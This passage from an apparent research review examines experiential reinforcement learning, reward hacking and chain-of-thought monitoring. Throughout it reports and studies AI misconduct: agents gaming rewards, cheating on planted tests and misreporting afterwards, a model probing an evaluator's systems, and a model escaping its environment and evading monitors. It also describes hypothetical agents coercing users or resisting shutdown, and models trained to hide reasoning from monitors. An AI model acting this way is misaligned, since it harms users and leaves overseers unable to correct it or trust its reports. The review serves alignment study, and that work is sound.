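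Part of the explanation is in how the training works. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, describe a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then reinforces each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

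If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that it needs a new idea to solve.

AlphaGo's search had a bonus that eventually forced it to try moves it had neglected. This method has nothing similar, and the model mostly tries solutions to which it already assigns high probability. Nguyen (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that training strengthens solutions that were already likely and suppresses rarer correct ones, which would explain why pass@256 falls. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves. Text has vastly more possibilities, and random text almost never solves a problem,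 so Yue and colleagues argue that a language model has to start from what it learned from human writing and then has trouble finding solutions beyond it.

One way to get past this limit is to show the model solutions it would not have tried. Cai and colleagues took about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to trial and error. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) was on average 9.8 points higher than at the start, while ordinary training lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model can solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions. In these experiments, the model learned new methods by imitation and became reliable at them through trial and error, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect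 from Silver and Sutton.

Other researchers dispute the pessimistic conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that training improves reasoning by this measure. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features in a model that were inactive early in training and active by the end. This suggests that training built something new, although a new feature does not necessarily let the model solve new problems.

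A model might also create a new strategy by combining old skills, but the evidence is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored near zero in most tests that called for a new approach. *Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training on problems made of two linked parts. A model with four billion weights scored 69% on three-part problems after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary training. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain the difference, because its trial-and-error training extended a model's ability to link steps into longer chains only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.

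*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the broadest check on single-answer problems, supports the pessimists. It compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the earlier version could sometimes solve. Problems that the earlier version had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that at first seemed solvable only after training, just 3.5% still did after Yang resampled the answers or read them. However, the starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less to discover.

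Agents that act over many steps may be different, as Yue and colleagues themselves suggested, citing Silver and Sutton. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used trial and error to train a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first one finds. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the model could answer 77 before training and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one. This could be chance, because the same model gained three and lost three on mathematics problems outside its training. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model that learned from expert searches on the same training questions could answer only 73. The trial-and-error model could answer nine questions that this copy could not, and missed one that the copy could answer.

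In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for trained agents. Across four kinds of task, including programming and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of their untrained versions however many attempts both had. Yet their individual actions were no better. Given the same situation, the trained agent chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% of the time in a simple grid game. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained agent made the better next move about two-thirds of the time.

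Most of the trained agent's individual actions were fairly likely under the untrained model, but that model would rarely have produced the whole sequence. For example, a model that would take each of 50 steps 80% of the time will produce the full sequence about once in 70,000 attempts. So an agent can learn something new without taking any step that looks strange. An overseer who waits for a move as strange as AlphaGo's move 37 could miss it, because each step would look ordinary.

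So far, trial and error has mostly made language models more reliable at what they could already do, though there are some signs of new strategies in longer tasks. Most of these experiments used small models (the largest that Yang tested has 32 billion weights), and the results may not carry over to the far larger models that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

### Unfamiliar does not mean better

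Silver and Sutton are right that an agent rewarded only by people's predictions will probably learn to act in line with any mistaken belief those people share. This is a good reason to measure results where possible, although designers then have to choose measurements that an agent cannot easily game. It does not justify favouring a strategy because people dislike it, since raters give low scores to bad plans as well as to good plans they do not understand.

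Suppose raters score 100 of the health agent's plans below 5, and three of those plans work better than the familiar one. Someone who picked one of the 100 at random, on the theory that great ideas look strange at first, would do worse than the familiar plan 97 times out of 100. Finding the three better plans would require the sleep records, which would be just as useful if the plans had looked ordinary. AlphaGo Zero played its first games with random weights, and a beginner could have beaten it then, although its play was at least as far from human play as anything it did later.

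## Rewards taken from the world and corrected by users

Someone still has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton list about two dozen quantities that an agent could read from the world, including error rates, exam results, sales and energy use. They think an agent that pursued only one of these might become very capable but would be of little use to a person who wanted something else. So they sketch a way to turn a user's goal into a reward, and to correct the reward when it proves wrong.

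### Two nested optimisations

In their sketch, the reward comes from a neural network. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the world, and puts out a single number, which the agent learns to raise. From time to time the user reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation. They give no formula, but it could be written like this:

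inner problem: π_w = the policy π that maximises E[ Σ r_w(s, g) ]

outer problem: choose w to maximise E[ F(π_w) ]

Here g is the user's stated goal, and s is what the agent observes on a given day, such as sensor readings and messages. A network with weights w turns these into the reward r_w(s, g). Σ sums the rewards over all days, and E averages over chance events. The solution to the inner problem is π_w, the policy the agent learns when the network has weights w. F is the user's feedback after living with that policy, and the outer problem is to find weights that lead to a policy she likes. In practice both problems would be solved at once, with many steps on the inner problem for each step on the outer one.

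In the paper's example, a user asks for help with her fitness, and the network returns some function of her heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose that function is

r = a × (heartbeats per minute below 70) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (thousands of steps)

and that a, b and c all start at 1. (These numbers are invented.) On an ordinary day her resting heart rate is 66, she sleeps seven hours and she walks 8,000 steps, so the reward is 4 + 7 + 8 = 19. The agent discovers that steps are the easiest reading to raise, and sends her out walking before dawn. She now sleeps five and a half hours and walks 12,000 steps, and the reward rises to 4 + 5.5 + 12 = 21.5. After a month she is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. The outer problem responds by raising b to 4. The ordinary day now earns 4 + 28 + 8 = 40 and the day with the early walk earns 4 + 22 + 12 = 38, so the agent lets her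 sleep.

A score of 3 does not show which weight to change, so the system might have to try several changes before one made her happier. It would learn faster if she explained her score. In his DeepMind podcast interview, Silver imagines a user telling the system that she cares about her anxiety as well as her heart rate, and the system then adding anxiety to the mixture.

The scheme is appealing because it needs little from people. The tracker takes readings all day, and the user gives feedback once a month. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one could also treat her feedback as the agent's only real reward, and the network's output as an intermediate goal that the agent constructs for itself. On that view, the agent pursues her fitness only as a way to get her approval.

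### A plan that fools the tracker

The health agent that chose between a familiar, a novel and an impressive sleep plan learned to recommend the novel one, evening walks and late dinners, once its reward was extra sleep. Now add a fourth plan, a strong sedative every night. The tracker records 90 more minutes of sleep, but the user is no better rested and drags herself through the day. The reward network also reads her daily steps, although it gives them no weight at first:

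reward = extra minutes of sleep + b × (extra daily steps ÷ 100)

Suppose b starts at 0 and each complaint from the user raises it by 0.5.

| Plan | Extra sleep recorded | Change in daily steps | Reward at first | Reward after seven complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Novel | 45 minutes | +500 | 45 | 62.5 |
| Impressive | 5 minutes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sedative | 90 minutes | −1,000 | 90 | 55 |

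After six complaints, the sedative and the novel plan both have a reward of 60, and the seventh puts the novel plan ahead. If the user complains every week, the correction takes seven weeks. If the designers wait for three months of readings before each adjustment, she takes the sedative for 21 months.

This works because she feels the harm and because one of the readings reflects it. Suppose instead that the sedative leaves her cheerful and active but damages her health ten years later. She has no reason to complain, so b stays at 0 and the sedative still scores 90 to the novel plan's 45, however many reports she files. More sensors would help only if one of them detected the damage. The network could also learn to penalise sedatives directly, since the agent's recommendation is one of its inputs, but somebody would first have to find out that sedatives were the problem.

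### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But he thinks their plan would produce agents that cooperate with people only when cooperation benefits the agents. Byrnes has worked for years on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, and says neither he nor anyone else has a good plan yet.

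The sedative is a mild case of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high measured reward in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners ignored the race and drove in circles collecting points. Byrnes asks what a far more capable agent might do to earn the fitness reward. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen her recorded sleep, or force her to exercise on pain of death and stop her from turning the agent off. If its reward were her Spanish exam result in five years, it could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. Adding her satisfaction to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could force her to report that she was satisfied.

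An agent can also go wrong when its reward is right, because it judges its plans by its value function, which is only a learned estimate of future reward. A heating program that has heated one family's house all winter has learned that a warm house at dawn leads to good results. When the family goes on holiday, the program still rates a warm house highly and keeps heating the empty house, even though it loses a point for the gas and gains nothing for the warmth. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when the value function departs from the reward in situations unlike those the agent learned from.

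After a few mornings of wasted gas, the program's estimate will fall. Byrnes accepts that learning corrects such mistakes afterwards, but that is too late for some plans, such as an agent's plan to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward. An agent that invents original plans will also often be in situations it has not met before. His clearest example is a person who refuses an addictive drug, following a learned judgement against what the brain's reward system would favour. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect rewrite their own reward. That is good for them, but a designer who had written an agent's reward and was relying on it would be alarmed if the agent did the same.

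Developers normally deal with both problems by trial and error. They train the agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. For the boat, they could give points for passing markers along the course. Byrnes expects this approach to work for some time and then fail abruptly, because an agent that plans well enough will anticipate being corrected and plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while people are watching and secretly gather the means to resist being switched off. There might be warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at concealment, but Byrnes thinks developers would train these away and believe they had solved the problem.

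He also considers the nested optimisation, in which a small learning system inside the reward uses the user's verdicts of "good" and "bad" to set the weights on a hundred measurements. He calls this choice of weights a "100-dimensional snake pit", because if every possible setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, it does not matter how well the system chooses among them.

The argument depends on the word "every". For a sleep app that can only give advice, some settings are better than others, as the table above shows. Byrnes's worst cases all involve an agent that can coerce people or escape their control, and for such an agent he can find a disastrous way to maximise any of the rewards proposed so far. He has not shown that no safe combination exists, and Silver and Sutton have not named one.

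Byrnes also trusts today's language models more than the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, because a language model learns by imitating human text and so picks up ordinary human decency. An agent that learns only from its own rewards will also learn how people behave, but a reward based on heart rates and step counts gives it no reason to behave the same way.

### The case for correcting as one goes

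When the podcast host Hannah Fry pointed out to Silver that an agent told to minimise someone's heart rate could bring it down to zero, he answered that people would give feedback at a higher level. He applied this to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. If the agent's overall goal is human well-being and it responds to signs of distress, he argued, it will change course as soon as its paperclip production starts to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

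Silver and Sutton compare the process to how people set goals for each other. A manager who sees her staff gaming a sales target changes the target. They concede that, as with people, this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Distress is a useful signal because the user does not have to understand what is wrong. The woman on the sedative can report that she feels awful without knowing any pharmacology, while an expert who judged the plan in advance would have needed to know how the drug works. But this defence assumes that the agent treats distress as a reason to stop. Byrnes objects that a capable agent could also reduce the *signs* of distress, and the formula gives it equal credit for that.

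A commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful and argued that companies may have to solve much of the problem before they can get powerful agents. AlphaZero could become superhuman by trial and error because nobody can cheat at chess or Go by fooling the scorer. In messier work, an agent that fakes its results never becomes very good at the real task. Byrnes replied that companies could withhold the reward until they were sure the results were real. For example, someone could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, wait, check that the money was real and honestly made, and only then press a button that rewards it. He thinks this would work until the agent was able to seize the button. He does not think it would work for AI safety research, because experts disagree about which arguments are sound and the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced the judges.

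Delaying rewards is easy to combine with Silver and Sutton's proposal, and it would catch many cases of gaming that show up within a few months. It also bears on their claim that slow physical experiments put a natural brake on AI. During a two-year drug trial, neither the agent nor the people overseeing it can learn whether the drug works. The brake helps if people use that time to examine the agent in other ways, but it doesn't slow actions that take effect at once, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong address.

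Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, but his views on the wider question are clearer in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with him that September. Asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton said the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be nuts. When Patel suggested giving AI systems sound values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. He agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. He thinks it is inevitable that AI, or people enhanced by it, will eventually take over from humanity as it is now, and that people should be wary of trying to control the far future.

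Sutton and Byrnes disagree partly about what to aim for. According to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced agents autonomy one day. In 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI is exaggerated and stoked by people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). But if change is to be voluntary, agents must not deceive or coerce people, and Sutton does not explain how to ensure that. He also told Patel that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in the method makes that solution carry over well to new ones. Sutton was talking about competence, but his point strengthens Byrnes's case because a value function is usually a network that learns in the same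 way.

### How often current agents cheat

In the same comments, in 2025, Byrnes guessed that AI companies would very soon fix the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3 without needing any new ideas. That was too optimistic. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine current agents on tasks in ten categories. Most of the tasks contained a planted opportunity to cheat. In one of them, an agent had to work out from visual clues where someone had taken a photograph, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. The agent could notice the pointer without penalty, but trying to read the file counted as cheating. Overall rates ran from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (For one category, the researchers measured how far an agent shifted its forecasts towards the user's opinion and averaged that score in with the rest.)

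In another task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened the file in its next action. Reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the researchers told it to submit its own work. The software around the model also affected how often it cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases when it ran in its maker's own software and in 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative, so a developer who tested only one set-up could badly misjudge how often the model cheats in the other.

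Cheating has increased between some generations of models and decreased between others. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than current models on matched tasks and used fewer of those they found. But Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases across nine categories, while the newer Opus 5.5 did so in only about 11%, which suggests that developers can still make large improvements. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted. The high scores do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work either, since most jobs do not have an answer key in view.

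These tests did not train the agents, so the agents must already have had the tendency. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence that trial-and-error training contributes to it. Of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 13.9%. It is also the closest of the 13 to what Silver and Sutton have in mind, because it learned to reason by trial and error without first studying worked examples. In a comparison of models with and without trial-and-error training, the rate without it was 0.6%.

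Thaman also found that simple changes to close off the shortcuts reduced cheating by 87.7%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. This supports the view that designers can fix a faulty reward once they know where the fault is. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. They may avoid cheating only when they can find an honest solution, which is a bad sign for agents meant to solve problems that nobody has solved.

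Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends heavily on how a model is trained, not only on its ability. In one exercise, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model kept trying and eventually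 ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation system. This set off a security alert, but AISI says it did no damage.

### Correction inside an AI company

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the cycle of training, observing and fixing works in practice. Anthropic published it after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks, and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

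The cycle worked here because people could see the habit and return to a version of the model from before it began. But by spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including rewards that could be gamed. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in use.

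To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models had gamed or could have gamed. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. None of the public Anthropic models put through the same security simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows that gaming ordinary tasks can lead to much more dangerous behaviour. It also gives some support to Byrnes's prediction that agents will work around their overseers, although Anthropic chose this model's training to make it misbehave.

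Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI also partly blamed its reinforcement learning tasks for a serious incident of its own. OpenAI has introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. That same month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledged that the company's checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

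All these models were first trained on human text, which Byrnes counts as a source of decent behaviour. An agent that started from nothing, as Ineffable Intelligence's investor describes, would lack that source. But it might not know at first what a grader or an answer key was, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would cheat.

### Noticing harm in time

Anthropic has staff and automated monitors watching for trouble, but in Silver and Sutton's sketch much of that work falls to the user. Her corrections prevent lasting harm only if

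d + n × k < h

where d is the time until she notices something wrong, n is the number of reports needed to change the agent's behaviour, k is the time between reports, and h is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. If the woman on the sedative notices after one week and then reports weekly, the agent changes its advice after 1 + 7 × 1 = 8 weeks. That is soon enough if she would become dependent on the drug after six months, but too late if it takes six weeks.

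When harm is delayed, d is large. A diet might damage the kidneys over ten years, and an education agent might raise a child's marks while putting her off reading for life. By the time the user complains, the agent may have given the same advice to millions of others. Some harm falls on people other than the user. If the Spanish agent obtains the exam paper in advance, its user may be delighted with her result. The other candidates lose out, but nobody measures their satisfaction.

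For some actions, h is close to zero. An agent that publishes a patient's records or wipes the only copy of a file has done the damage before anyone can report it. Feedback may stop the agent from doing so again, but an agent that had copied itself beyond its owners' control could ignore the feedback.

An agent that learns from complaints may also learn to delay them, in which case d grows as the agent gets better at delaying them. A doctor who tests her blood without relying on the agent's reports could shorten d again, if he knows what to test for.

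More frequent reports would reduce k, but they would also penalize any plan that feels worse before it feels better, as the evening walks might.

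## Reasoning that is no longer written in human language

If the woman on the sedative, or someone acting for her, could read the agent's plan before it acted, nobody would have to wait for the harm to show. Today's language models often allow this because they write out their reasoning in words first. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, so they expect agents to move away from it. A medium that suits the agent better could easily be harder for an overseer to read.

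### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The most advanced models have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A transformer writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it runs the text so far up through the stack once. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom.

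A layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above, so a result at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written word. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, each of which needs the answer to the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each do one step. The model can complete 100 steps in a single run, so it has to write down its progress at least four times before it can answer. An overseer can read those notes or have a monitor read them. The monitor is usually another language model, because there is far too much text for people to read.

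Tomek Korbak and many other researchers made this argument in 2025, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gave it a mathematical form. The argument applies only to long chains of steps. A transformer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel in one run, so it may not need notes for a task that splits into independent parts. Planning is less likely to split this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, no short chain of calculation can solve the general planning problem that reinforcement learning agents face. An agent that plans far ahead would then have to write things down, search outside the network as AlphaGo did, or be able to reason at length inside the network.

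The argument also has a gap, because it shows that the information must be in the text but not that anyone can understand it. Shah and Farquhar (2026) acknowledge this on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. People can usually understand the text because the model first learned to predict human writing, so it uses words roughly as people do. Nothing would lead an agent trained without that first step to use words this way. Shah and Farquhar add that chains of thought are often inaccurate on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without one, and more informative on hard tasks.

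### Two ways to reason without writing

In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed a model that reasons in "continuous thoughts". It feeds the activations from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer, instead of picking a word, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. A transformer that picks each word from a list of 150,000 passes on about 17 bits of information at a time, the equivalent of 17 yes-or-no answers. Passing on 2,000 activations of 16 bits each would raise that to 32,000 bits. Nobody knows how much of this capacity a model would use, but the possible increase makes the method appealing.

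Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, are less radical. Geiping and colleagues' 2025 design runs the same block of layers several times before it picks a word, and it can run more loops for a harder problem. The model may still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between words. Looping can also save money, because a looped model can need less computing power for each request.

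Both designs are forms of latent reasoning, which takes place in a network's activations without appearing as text. Researchers can read some of what activations represent, but far less reliably than they can read English. Reasoning that humans cannot read may still be of a familiar kind. For example, a looped model may be doing the same arithmetic in its activations that it used to write out. Latent reasoning alone therefore does not show that an agent has found Silver and Sutton's better ways of thinking, though it does make it harder to tell whether the agent has.

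### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

Counting layers is a poor way to compare such designs, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead imagine breaking a network's calculation into the simplest possible operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps in a row: four sums side by side, then two, then one. The depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of such steps, in the most efficient arrangement of reasonable size:

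depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

Here f is the function the network computes, and a circuit is one way to arrange the operations. The size limit (a polynomial in the number of weights) rules out a table that lists the answer to every possible input. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. For a standard transformer, every written token is a readable point, so the depth count restarts at each token.

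A standard transformer's depth grows slowly as the model gets bigger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the depth of four models in Google's Gemma 3 family. The limit is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

Someone has to decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule, developed at the safety organisation Redwood Research. A point counts if the model produces tokens there whose meanings it first learned from material people can understand, and if nobody has since turned those tokens into a code for something else. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives a rough formula:

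depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is the number of activations per token, and length is the number of tokens in the text. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 65,536 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of width and length are 12 and 16. Each layer therefore contributes 48 + 16 + 17 = 81, and the depth is 60 × 81 = 4,860. Looping multiplies this depth by the number of loops, and continuous thought multiplies it by the number of thoughts.

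| Model | How it reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers | Writes 1,000 tokens | 4,860 |
| 120 layers | Writes 1,000 tokens | 9,720 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | Writes 1,000 tokens | 9,720 |
| 60 layers, looped ten times | Writes 1,000 tokens | 48,600 |
| 60 layers, continuous thought | Has 1,000 thoughts without writing | 4,860,000 |

A modest amount of looping is therefore no worse than adding layers. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and ten loops would take this model to nearly three times that. Depth has grown so slowly in open models that even doubling it by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

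Developers can calculate depth before they train a model, when the design is easiest to change, so the measure doesn't capture what training does to the text. A model whose chain of thought had become gibberish would keep the same depth, because Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count tokens as readable even after heavy reinforcement learning. Some depth figures are also misleading. Redwood Research attributes the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, because it comes from long chains of very small calculations.

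Experiential agents would do badly on this measure. An agent that runs for months and stores its memories as activations can build each day's reasoning on the previous day's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that no one can then calculate a limit on its depth from its design. If an agent had never learned from human material, none of its outputs would count as readable under Redwood's rule, even if it wrote constantly.

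### What has to hold for monitoring to work

Depth concerns only whether a model has to write out its reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions that must all hold for a chain of thought to be monitorable, and propose a disclosure for developers to make about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed disclosure |
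|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Latent reasoning | Access to the raw text for qualified outsiders, and details of the model's design |
| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the real computation | Invented justifications, hidden codes | Results from several different tests |
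| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | A weak monitor, or one that colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| The text adds something to watching the model's actions | The text becomes too poor to help | Detection rates with and without the text |

Researchers usually call text that reflects the real computation *faithful*. This condition is the hardest to check, and no single test catches all three of the following problems. The health agent might choose the sedative because of the tracker readings but then write about the user's stress instead. To catch this, researchers add a hint to the prompt and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the text mentions it. The agent might also need to write something only to gain computing time, in which case the words themselves mean little. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting steps and checking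 whether the answer gets worse. Finally, the exact choice of words might carry a hidden message, in which case rewording the text without changing its meaning would make the agent perform worse.

If the last condition fails because monitors have become so good at judging actions that the text adds little, that could be good news. An overseer seems unlikely to judge actions that well when facing something like move 37, since Redmond could see exactly what AlphaGo had done but could not tell whether it was good.

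### How training spoils the text

Developers can unintentionally make a model's chain of thought less revealing. If they punish a model for what it writes, it may learn to stop mentioning its misbehaviour while still misbehaving. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced this in a small model that wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the tests it could see and for getting past a monitor that read its reasoning. After training, the model gamed the tests in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those.

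Milder pressures can also make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers like short reasoning because it is cheaper, so Anwar and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to be brief. They had another model rate its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. In a third experiment, following a method from Haskins and colleagues, they trained the same model on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected it reasoning about concealment. None of them contained an example of disguised reasoning. Afterwards, the model denied real defects in 55.6% of cases, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. An agent that learns continually could encounter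 descriptions of its own monitors in a similar way.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a problem closer to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because it requires no pressure on the text at all, only a faulty reward. They used three tasks:

- The model had to keep its answer within a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
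- The model had to score two answers that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to write a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

Three open models were trained on each task with a faulty reward, along with control copies that received the correct one. By the end of training, the models with the faulty reward did what it favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In the first task, a model could write three times the permitted number of words while reasoning in its chain of thought about how to stay within the limit. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor did slightly better on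 two of the tasks but no better on the task of judging answers, because the models hardly ever wrote that they were favouring Gemini.

The contradiction between instruction and reward does not fully explain why monitoring was poor. It remained about as poor when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The models mostly wrote about the prompt's instructions and separately learned what was rewarded.

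This would be a serious problem for the health agent that is rewarded for recorded sleep. It is instructed to help the user, so its chain of thought might well discuss her rest and her worries while it recommends the sedative, and an overseer who read all of it might find nothing wrong.

### Training the text to be informative

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. After a training run, they showed another language model some of the outputs and their rewards, and it proposed eight descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then retrained the original model from the beginning, including the description in half of its attempts and teaching it to reason the same way when the description was absent. The monitor now caught 85% of cases instead of 18%, because the models wrote things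 like "We need to produce buggy solution". But the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, especially in the judging task.

Even after retraining, the models did what the faulty reward favoured 79% of the time, so the description may be more useful than the retraining. A developer who reads that the reward favours answers by Gemini can fix the reward. However, the method can only describe a flaw that shows in the outputs and their rewards. For the health agent, it would probably report that the reward favours plans with more recorded sleep, which everyone already knew, but not that the sedative does harm ten years later.

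Anwar and colleagues tried to repair the text without knowing what was wrong with the model. They reward reasoning that helps predict what the model does next. For each prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair is

reward = [log p(o | z) − log (average of p(o | z′))] ÷ length of o

where o is the output, z is the reasoning that led to it, p(o | z) is the probability of the output given that reasoning, and the average runs over every piece of reasoning z′ for the same prompt, including z. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning, and of 20%, 10% and 10% after three others. The average is 30%, and log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) is about 0.98 before dividing by the length. If the probability were 80% after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would tell a monitor nothing about the output.

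A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains of thought, because a monitor is most likely to miss something there.

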